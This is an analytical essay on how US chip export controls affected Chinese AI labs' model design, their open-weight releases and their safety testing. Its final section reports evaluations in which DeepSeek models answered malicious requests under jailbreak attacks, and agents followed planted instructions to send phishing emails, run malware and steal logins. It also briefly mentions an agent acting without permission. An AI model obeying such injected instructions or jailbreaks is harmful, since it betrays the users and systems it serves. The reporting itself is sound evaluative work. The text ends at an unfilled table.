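| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
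| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | 6 billion | 4.8% |

Qwen describes Qwen3-Next as "designed for extreme efficiency." According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the team presents the 2026 successor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a preview of Qwen4 and a departure from simply adding parameters. The table's parameter count for this model excludes a lookup table of another 51 billion. If scarcity were the main reason for using so few parameters at a time, Qwen's models should use a larger share of theirs than DeepSeek's do, because Alibaba is less short of compute. The share is larger in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next but barely so in Qwen3-Next, and the models differ so much in size that I would not draw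 a conclusion from the difference. OpenAI's model is better evidence that labs can arrive at this design without scarcity, though by August 2025 American labs had seen what DeepSeek could do.

Numbers have also continued to shrink, from 8 bits to 4. Four bits allow only 16 values, and rounding a finished model that coarsely can damage it. Developers therefore use quantization-aware training, in which the model runs on rounded numbers late in its training while the developer keeps a precise copy to update. Moonshot AI added the rounding to its K2 Thinking model only in post-training, although people often describe Kimi as "natively" 4-bit and the company's *Kimi K2 Thinking* uses the word too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the model's successor, reports that K3's rounding also began after the main run, with fine-tuning. V4 works this way as well. *Attn-QAT* (2026) distinguishes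 quantization-aware training from native low-bit training, in which a developer does the multiplications in low precision throughout, usually from the start.

The two methods save different things. Rounding late makes a model smaller and easier to serve but doesn't reduce the cost of the main training run. DeepSeek notes that on existing chips, V4's 4-bit weights reduce the memory it needs but don't raise the peak rate of arithmetic. Saving memory is valuable to a lab with many users and few chips, but also to almost everyone else. OpenAI also released gpt-oss with 4-bit expert weights, and NVIDIA (2026), not Qwen, made the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for developers.

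A lab can quickly use up its efficiency gains, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. The company estimates that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as K2's did. Yet the specification sheet for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, nearly three times DeepSeek V3's, and the company recommends running it on systems that join at least 64 chips with fast links. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts K3's price of $15 per million output tokens with R1's deep discount. Even at that price, Moonshot ran short of compute and had to pause new subscriptions, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

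### Borrowing compute through distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also saves compute, because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error.

Labs routinely distill their own models. V4 learned from more than ten specialist models that DeepSeek had trained for fields such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek could give V4 each specialist's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold far more information than the finished text. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic mostly get only the text, so distilling a competitor's model is cruder.

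American labs allege that Chinese developers distill their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot check its account records.

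Even if the counts are right, exchanges on this scale cannot replace the main training run. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is probably a high estimate, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of V3's training data. They could help much more in post-training, where a fairly small set of good examples can teach a model to reason through problems or use tools. DeepSeek also thought open models used too little compute at this stage.

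American labs made distillation harder in 2026, the same year that Washington restricted chip rentals. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can partly substitute for chips, so a lab that can no longer rent enough chips has more use for those answers just as they become harder to get. But a lab that is behind would want them even with plenty of chips, because copying a leader usually takes less work than rediscovering what it knows.

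A distilled model inherits only some of the original's safeguards. It learns from the answers its developer collects, and a developer who wants better coding collects answers about code. Few of these are refusals, so they do little to train the model to refuse. American companies also check requests and answers with separate filters, and training on the answers does not copy these filters. Anthropic argues that distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep its protections. But if Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can train a model on that explanation. The distilled model mainly gains general skill at reasoning and coding, and how well it is safeguarded then depends on its developer.

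### Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published in late January just after DeepSeek's R1 model had sent American technology shares down, argued that the controls may be accelerating Chinese AI because "Scarcity fosters innovation." It reasoned that engineers who can't solve a problem by adding chips have to find a better method, and that China will still have those methods once it makes its own advanced chips. The argument was conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. They seem to be, but they cover a single training run, so they don't show that the company needed little compute overall.

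Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), pointing out that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for twelve years. On this view, V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected by the end of 2024, with or without controls.

We can check that trend against V3, which Lin and Heim call a GPT-4-level model and which appeared 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it should have fallen about sixfold in that time. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many, which is in line with the trend. V3 is better than the original GPT-4, though, so the true gain was somewhat larger than the trend.

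V3 looks much more exceptional when compared with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released only five months earlier. The trend predicts a compute saving of about a third over that time, but V3 outperformed the Llama model with about a tenth of the compute per token, on a similar amount of text. Some of that lead comes from Meta's choice of a dense design, which was simpler and more stable to train, over a more efficient design that was already available.

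Prices have since fallen even faster than Lin and Heim's trend. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a lab one year behind the leaders could match their old score for about a thirteenth of the old cost just by keeping up with normal practice. Cheap Chinese models are therefore weak evidence of anything special about China. The trend doesn't settle the dispute, though, because DeepSeek published its methods and other developers could use them. If the controls made DeepSeek more inventive, the trend already includes some of the resulting savings. Jin and colleagues' counts of efficiency papers don't help much either, because total Chinese AI research was growing at the same time.

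Lin and Heim of RAND also argue that if having less compute produced better innovation, small startups would lead the field instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. But Brookings's argument doesn't require scarcity to produce better innovation overall. Scarcity could make a lab unusually good at saving compute and still leave it behind its competitors. DeepSeek fits this description. It estimated that its V4 model trailed the best American models by about three to six months in reasoning.

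The other, more damaging argument rests on Lin and Heim's conclusion that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek acquired its 10,000 A100s before the controls began and trained V3 on H800s, which they consider a match for the restricted H100 in performance. If DeepSeek was not yet very short of good chips, V3 can't be strong evidence of how a shortage affects a lab, for better or worse.

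DeepSeek's methods may also come from its history. It grew out of High-Flyer, a computerized trading firm, and such firms reward people who can make code run faster on the machines they already have. DeepSeek wrote its own training software "from the ground up" and programmed Nvidia's chips at a level that few AI developers use. High-Flyer's engineers may well have worked this way even without export controls. I think this background explains much of the careful engineering in V3, but it can't explain why Alibaba and Moonshot, which don't share it, ended up with similar designs. Those similarities seem more likely to come from the whole field adopting methods that work.

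The controls changed some of DeepSeek's engineering. They led it to avoid one common way of dividing work between chips, kept its training cluster small and gave it more reason to make its code run on Huawei's hardware. But DeepSeek would probably have had reason to develop its major efficiency methods even with unrestricted access to chips. More chips would also have let it test more ideas, train on a larger scale and serve more people, as its engineers have said.

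## Did scarcity lead Chinese labs to publish their model weights?

A lab without enough chips to serve all its users can publish its model's weights and let other companies run the model for the rest. This is the most direct way chip denial could have made Chinese labs more open. The explanation fits Moonshot fairly well. The company had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, but other companies could download the model and sell access to it.

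### How other companies' chips can replace the lab's own

The developer of a closed model decides who may run it, so customers' requests go to the developer's own chips or to a cloud company under contract. Once the weights are public, any inference provider can run the model. Inference providers own or rent chips and charge people to use models on them. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) counts at least 16 providers based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. American providers such as Together AI and Fireworks also run Chinese models on American chips.

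US rules still allow an American company to run DeepSeek's published model for a French customer. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not prohibit this, because the company is supplying compute to the French customer and not to a Chinese company. The model can therefore run on chips that DeepSeek is not allowed to buy.

A chip shortage also reduces the revenue a lab loses by publishing its model's weights. Suppose three million people would pay to use a model, and half would switch to another provider if the weights were public. A lab with enough chips for everyone would lose 1.5 million customers by publishing. A lab with chips for only one million would lose none, because 1.5 million people would still want its service. It might have to cut its price to match other providers, but it would still lose much less revenue than the first lab.

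Outside users can also help the lab. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were based on Chinese ones. The original developer can study these adaptations and use the best ideas in its next model. Some outsiders also get the models working on Chinese chips. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), SiliconFlow had DeepSeek's R1 running on Huawei's chips a couple of weeks after its release. That saved DeepSeek some work and gave its users a supply of chips that Washington could not easily cut off.

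Other companies' chips are a limited substitute for a lab's own, since the lab cannot train its next model on them. Publishing frees the lab's chips for research only if it would otherwise have used them to serve the customers who now use those companies. That could matter a good deal to Qwen, whose head has said that serving models takes most of the team's compute.

A lab can use other companies' chips without publishing its weights, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and still sells access through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A Chinese lab doing this would have to trust a foreign cloud company with its weights, and foreign customers would have to trust a secret model from China. Publishing the weights eases the customers' worry because it lets them run the model on machines they control. So scarcity probably leads to open weights only when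 a lab also has trouble selling a closed model abroad. Adapting a model to Chinese chips doesn't require publishing it either. Huawei's chips supported DeepSeek-V3.2 on the day it came out, so Huawei had presumably received the model in advance.

### What Qwen and DeepSeek have released

If this trade drove the labs' decisions, they should have become more open as their serving problems grew. The two main labs followed that pattern only loosely.

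| Year | Qwen, weights published | Qwen, kept closed | DeepSeek, weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Qwen-7B (August), Qwen-72B (November) | The first Tongyi Qianwen service (April) | DeepSeek Coder and DeepSeek LLM (November) |
| 2024 | Qwen2 (June), Qwen2.5 (September) | Qwen-Max-0428 | V2 (May), V3 (December) |
| 2025 | Qwen3 (April), Qwen3-Omni (September) | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max | R1 (January), V3.2 (December) |
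| 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max in a reduced version, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (both August) | Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen4-Max (November) | V4 |

Qwen has had two product lines almost from the start. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a line of open models and a line of larger, closed models called Max. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max in 2025, it compared the model with its own open Qwen2.5-72B, so customers could see what they would gain by paying.

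This history doesn't fully fit the common description of China as committed to openness. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, though the model ranks first among Chinese models in training compute, data and size in Luong's (2026) comparison of leading 2025 models. The comparison appears in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the same paper, Luong writes that China has gone "all in" on open source.

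In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of a Max model for the first time. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max about ten days after it began selling access to the model on August 3. The published version handles only text, so customers who want image input or the built-in tools still have to use Alibaba's cloud.

Few individuals could run even the reduced version. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits each. 华尔街见闻 reports that running it requires at least two servers of Nvidia's B300 chips, or AMD's equivalent. Companies with large numbers of advanced chips are therefore the most able to use the weights, as we would expect if the hosting argument is right.

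But Alibaba replaced the permissive Apache 2.0 license it used for Qwen3 with a more restrictive one written for this model. A company that sells access to AI models, or sells AI assistants for office work, needs Alibaba's permission for commercial use if its corporate group has taken in more than $50 million over twelve months. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 also requires some model hosts to get permission, though the details differ. These terms suggest that both companies want their models to spread on other people's chips and want a share of the money.

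On November 16, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights. The model has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships," but among the Max models only Qwen3.8 had been open, so Alibaba was mostly returning to its old practice. The company promised smaller versions of Qwen4 soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but did not commit to opening the largest.

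Alibaba's price gives a small clue about its reasons. It charges foreign customers $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, down from $6 for Qwen3.8-Max. A company that could not serve all its customers would have little reason to cut its price by a quarter, so Alibaba may have had enough chips to sell the model itself. It could also have cut the price to win customers from Moonshot, or because each token had become cheaper to produce.

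DeepSeek's record is much simpler, because it has published the weights of all its main models. Its licenses also became more permissive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the December 2024 license for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

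The hosting argument cannot explain how the policy of publishing weights began. DeepSeek published its first models in November 2023, when it had a large stock of chips and hardly any users. It became famous only after R1. Its trouble serving users followed from the success of its open models, so it could only be a reason to keep publishing them.

### Why Moonshot and Z.ai opened their best models

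Moonshot and Z.ai are a better test because they began publishing their flagship models in 2025. Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in 2023 with a closed model. Z.ai had published smaller models, including a 9-billion-parameter version of GLM-4 in June 2024, but sold the full GLM-4 as a closed service. Moonshot published a small language model, Moonlight, in February 2025 and its flagship, Kimi K2, in July. Z.ai published its flagship, GLM-4.5, later that month.

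Two events in January 2025 could explain Z.ai's change. On January 16 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Four days later DeepSeek released R1, and within a week or so much of the world had heard of it. The dates are too close together to tell from timing alone whether one event or both led to the change.

The behavior of other companies is more informative. Moonshot and Baidu made the same change without having been put on the list. Baidu, a search company whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. R1 is the cause common to all three companies, and Meinhardt and colleagues also describe the success of freely licensed models as pressuring competitors to release theirs. A company will have difficulty charging for its model if DeepSeek gives away one that is just as good.

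DeepSeek would probably have published R1's weights even without a chip shortage. It was already publishing its models, and most of the efficiency methods in V3, the model on which it built R1, made sense with or without a shortage. Scarcity may still have contributed indirectly by encouraging some of V3's efficiency.

Moonshot has continued to publish its best models. By November 5, 2026, it had released the weights of its newest flagship, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai has been less consistent, and by April 2026 it was keeping some new models closed. Both were short of chips that year, so scarcity alone cannot explain the difference. Most of Z.ai's income comes from customers who supply their own chips, so it can work around a shortage without releasing its models publicly.

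### The labs' own reasons and other motives

In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek complained about the chip ban but gave other reasons for openness. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when technology changes quickly, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and its engineers had the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He did not expect DeepSeek to close its models later, because he thought building a strong technical community was more important.

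Liang came closest to linking chip scarcity with openness when he talked about Chinese chips. He thought they had developed poorly partly because they lacked a community of people working at the frontier, and that China needed such people. That makes openness useful to Chinese chipmakers in the long run, but it is a different motive from publishing a model because DeepSeek cannot serve it. Founders tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, but Liang complained freely about the chip ban, so he had no obvious reason to hide a connection between it and openness if he saw one.

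The other companies' public explanations are closer to advertising. Zhang (2026) writes in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the aim is to lower costs and reduce barriers for developers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* has the subtitle "Advancing Open Intelligence," which presents openness as a goal in itself. Neither mentions a lack of chips, but companies rarely mention shortages when they launch a product.

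Meinhardt and colleagues identify a clearer commercial motive for Alibaba. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, hopes that people who start with a free Qwen model will later pay to run it, along with other software, on its cloud. Singapore's national AI program, for example, chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba cloud customers across Southeast Asia. This motive is stronger when Alibaba has more chips, because it gains little from attracting customers it lacks the capacity to serve. To the extent that Alibaba publishes for this reason, chip denial should make it less likely to release its model weights.

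Researchers at these labs have their own motive to publish, since it helps them earn credibility with scientists abroad. They also argue that outside users keep an open-source community alive and help the field improve. A chip shortage doesn't make either benefit much larger, because researchers who want others to read and use their work would want that at a well-equipped company too.

Luong emphasizes the role of the Chinese government, which wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices throughout the economy and wants to depend less on foreign technology. Cheap open models help with both. Local governments have offered cloud companies up to 50% off their electricity bills, and the state also subsidizes people's use of existing models. Even so, Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity.

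The Hugging Face article makes the strongest case that scarcity made it necessary for Chinese labs to publish their weights. It describes openness as a practical response to scarce compute, because labs that share their models do not each have to repeat the same expensive training. For example, DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the additional training that turned V3 into R1, and other labs could start from V3 too.

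This explains why Chinese AI as a whole benefits from sharing better than it explains why any one lab shares. A lab short of compute can save money by using other labs' models while keeping its own closed. DeepSeek needed V3 to train R1, but it didn't need to publish V3. An individual lab has reason to publish only if it gets something in return, such as customers, recruits or improvements by outsiders. Hugging Face also benefits from more openness because it runs the website where most of these models appear. It is careful about cause, though, and its article mostly says that scarcity "likely" encouraged the innovations it describes.

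Jin and colleagues' counts of copied code do not settle the matter either, since they do not cover the labs' own release decisions.

### What companies with plenty of chips do

If scarcity leads labs to publish their model weights, companies with more chips should publish less. ByteDance appears to fit this pattern. It is among China's largest buyers of AI chips, and in 2025 it kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, with far fewer chips, published their flagship models. However, ByteDance did publish a 36-billion-parameter model, Seed-OSS, and a widely used software library for training.

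ByteDance also has hundreds of millions of people using its other apps, so it can get attention for a new chatbot without giving the model away. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no such audience and needed to become known. We therefore cannot tell from this case alone whether chip scarcity or the need for publicity led them to publish their weights.

Alibaba's case supports the scarcity argument more strongly. The company has its own chip designer, T-Head, and it kept its largest models closed while publishing smaller ones. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that the company is training its next Qwen on T-Head's chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, disclosed this within days of the launch of Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba was gaining chips at about the time it closed its flagship.

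Chip scarcity seems a poor explanation for why Chinese labs published their model weights. Alibaba was already keeping Max models closed in 2024, and its chip supply cannot have changed enough between August and November 2026 to explain why it opened one flagship and closed the next. Baidu doesn't fit the explanation either. It designs its own chips and has done part of a model's training on a cluster of more than 5,000 of them, yet it moved from closed to open models in the same year as Moonshot.

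A large company also has the compute to make many models. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that Alibaba develops models of many sizes, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship because they have less compute. Alibaba can win users with a free small model and earn money from a closed large one. A lab with compute for only one good model has to give away its best work if it wants the attention that comes with an open release. Scarcity could therefore lead a lab to publish its flagship even if the lab had no trouble serving customers.

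American companies with plenty of chips also publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Luong cites reports from late 2025 that it might keep its next flagship, code-named Avocado, closed to compete directly with OpenAI. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and kept its stronger models closed. Alibaba did much the same with Qwen.

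But Chinese labs do publish stronger models. In a December 2025 ranking based on users' votes, which Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, 22 open models from five Chinese labs scored above gpt-oss-120b, the best open American model. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from Mistral.

Mistral has also published the weights of a leading model, although the controls do not target it, so a chip ban is not necessary for this behavior. Mistral is still short of compute because it has much less money than OpenAI or Google. Having less compute than the leaders may be enough to make a lab publish, whatever the cause of the shortage. A single company cannot establish that, and Mistral has another possible reason to publish, since it has European customers who want to run models on their own machines.

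These cases make it unlikely that chip denial started the Chinese practice of publishing weights. Qwen and DeepSeek adopted it in 2023, before they had many users to serve, and other companies followed after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Chip denial more plausibly affects which models' weights a lab publishes and how long it continues the practice. Moonshot is the clearest case, because it has more demand than it can serve and only one flagship model. For Alibaba, the effect is small and could even be in the opposite direction.

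### New restrictions on access to models

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to restrict access to models as well as chips, which could change how open Chinese labs are. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Washington later lifted the restrictions.

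The order gave foreign companies a good reason to want open weights. A business that depends on a closed American model can lose access overnight, but nobody can remotely switch off a model it has downloaded to its own machines. Chinese labs were the obvious alternative because they made most of the best open models, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month. K3 was also a very good model, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the order. Any demand the order created came from Washington withholding models rather than chips, so it should not count as an effect of chip denial.

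Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max while Beijing was considering its own limits on foreign access to China's best models, both open and closed. Officials had been discussing these limits since June, in talks that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from a simple registration system to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

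On October 16 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 restrictions. The bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restrictions matter more for openness. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they could apply to any model with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities.

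Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are all above the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it, though officials could still decide that its abilities are world-leading. A lab could also easily avoid a simple size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and using more of them for each token.

The draft's open-source exemption may not protect new releases. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the exemption covers AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. That includes Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, but not a model that Moonshot has trained and not yet published. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source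 exports. This suggests that a lab would need a license to publish a restricted model for the first time, and that Beijing could refuse to grant one.

The ministries closed the comment period on November 15 and do not appear to have published a final list since, so it is still unclear whether they will keep the size limit and whether they will count a first open release as an export. Even without final rules, exporters have had to register certain overseas technology transfers since October 16.

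The two largest recent releases don't show how the labs expect the rulemaking to end. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, during the comment period on the new rules. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model the day after the period ended. Alibaba may have been anticipating the rules, but it also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

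American policy may also have encouraged Beijing to act. The commerce ministry mentioned other countries' export controls when it explained the draft, although it called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at anyone. It also gave a safety reason, the risk that people will use AI to write malware and attack critical infrastructure. If the chip controls did contribute, they would be leading Beijing to make Chinese labs less open while also giving labs such as Moonshot a reason to stay open.

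The draft would be hardest on the labs with the fewest chips. It doesn't cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could keep selling access to a very large model abroad as long as it kept the weights to itself. Alibaba has the data centers to do that, but Moonshot already turns customers away and may soon find it much harder to rent American chips overseas. If Beijing also stopped Moonshot from publishing its largest models, many of its foreign customers would have no way to use them.

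## Do Chinese labs test and safeguard their models less because chips are scarce?

A lab with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among training, experiments, serving customers and safety work. Training and experiments improve its models, and serving customers brings in money. Safety testing does neither directly, so a manager who is short of chips may cut it first.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where several people in Chinese AI argued that American compute limits leave labs with less for testing, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. These people also wanted Washington to lift its restrictions, so they had a reason to blame them. None of them is reported to have named a test that a lab skipped for lack of chips.

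### How much compute safety work takes

Labs rarely reveal how much of their compute goes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never got that much. Export controls did not stop OpenAI from buying chips, so a lab can limit the compute it gives to safety work even without such controls.

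We can estimate the cost of testing a finished model. Suppose a lab gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1,000 difficult tasks, ten times each, and lets it use a million tokens per attempt. That is about the largest budget that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, allowed per task when it tested V4. The total is 10 billion tokens. At about two operations per token for each of V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, that comes to:

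2 × 49 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1 × 10^21 operations

Training the model took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about ten thousand times as many as these tests require. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even if they were ten times less efficient, the tests would take only about 0.1% as much chip time as the training run.

Many safety tests are far smaller, with a few hundred questions and short answers. DeepSeek clearly has enough compute to run tests of that size, since *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 report-writing tasks.

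Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests also takes little compute. Labs do it in post-training, which took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek counted for V3. Another company can also do it afterward. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

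Some safety work takes a lot of compute. A filter has to read every request and answer, so the compute it needs grows with the number of users. If a filter with 5 billion active parameters read everything that V4-Pro reads and writes, it would add roughly a tenth to the computation. That would matter to Qwen, which already uses most of its compute to serve customers, and to Moonshot, which has had to turn customers away. Research into how models might deceive people or escape control can also require training many experimental models.

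Chip denial may also leave engineers at Chinese labs less time for other work, including safety. Graylin and colleagues report that the labs spend a lot of engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. But testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends more on biologists than on chip programmers, and chip controls don't stop labs from hiring biologists.

### What the labs test and publish

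Chinese labs publish some safety results, but not consistently. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode by Nathan Labenz, cites a July 2026 review of ten major Chinese companies by Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing. Five had recently published a safety evaluation with at least one model, though not necessarily with every new one.

DeepSeek released a substantial safety report in September 2025 as a supplement to its Nature paper on R1. It had tested R1 on public and in-house question sets, in many languages, and against prompts designed to get around refusals. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its service made R1 much safer. In the paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged that an attacker could get dangerous plans out of R1 and that further training could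 weaken the public model's protections.

DeepSeek published this eight months after releasing R1's weights. According to Nature's news coverage, the company added details about safety in response to peer reviewers. An outside demand was apparently enough to get DeepSeek to disclose more, and the company could meet it with the chips it had.

Z.ai disclosed less about GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported no results of its own for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. Z.ai did report coding results, so it had run other tests.

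The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the table includes three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
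|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Risk assessment covers outside testing and tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack or copy itself without permission. All three Chinese companies failed because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. But the reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' misaligned behavior more openly than its peers, and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

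The Index relies on what companies disclose, so a low score can reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Some safety work goes on in private. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of visits to Chinese labs in spring 2026, describes a developer whose main challenge was preventing the company's agents from hacking websites. The team had built its own safety framework, drawing on work by the American evaluator METR.

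Several of the low grades are for things that need hardly any compute. None of the three Chinese companies has published a whistleblower policy or a safety framework, meaning a plan for which dangers to test for and what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The grades also did not improve after Washington loosened its H200 rules in January 2026. Between the winter and summer editions of the Index, Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. The American company xAI also fell from D to F, although it could buy as many chips as it could afford. The lower grades are only weak evidence against the scarcity explanation, because Chinese labs may not have received many more chips by then and the Future of Life Institute had added two indicators to the Index.

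Outside review is weak almost everywhere. The Index found that hardly any company lets a truly independent organization check its safety evaluations. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, too late to influence the release.

China has capable evaluators, but their powers are limited. Graylin and colleagues consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, but see little public evidence that it can require a company to hand over a model before release. The lab also builds models that compete with the ones it might test. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models but mostly reports its results without naming the companies,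 so customers cannot tell whose models are affected.

### How well the safeguards work

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common attack, compared with 8% for the American models.

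CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The testers planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with, and agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In one test reported by Ticong, the original R1 tried to send out security codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

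CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and the commerce secretary presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates." But the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, found a gap in the same direction. The academy's team gave models 120 harmful requests and another 96 that used attack techniques. A model scored zero for refusing, and more for a specific and convincing answer. All the models in this table used their reasoning modes.

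| Model | Weights | Score on plain harmful requests | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
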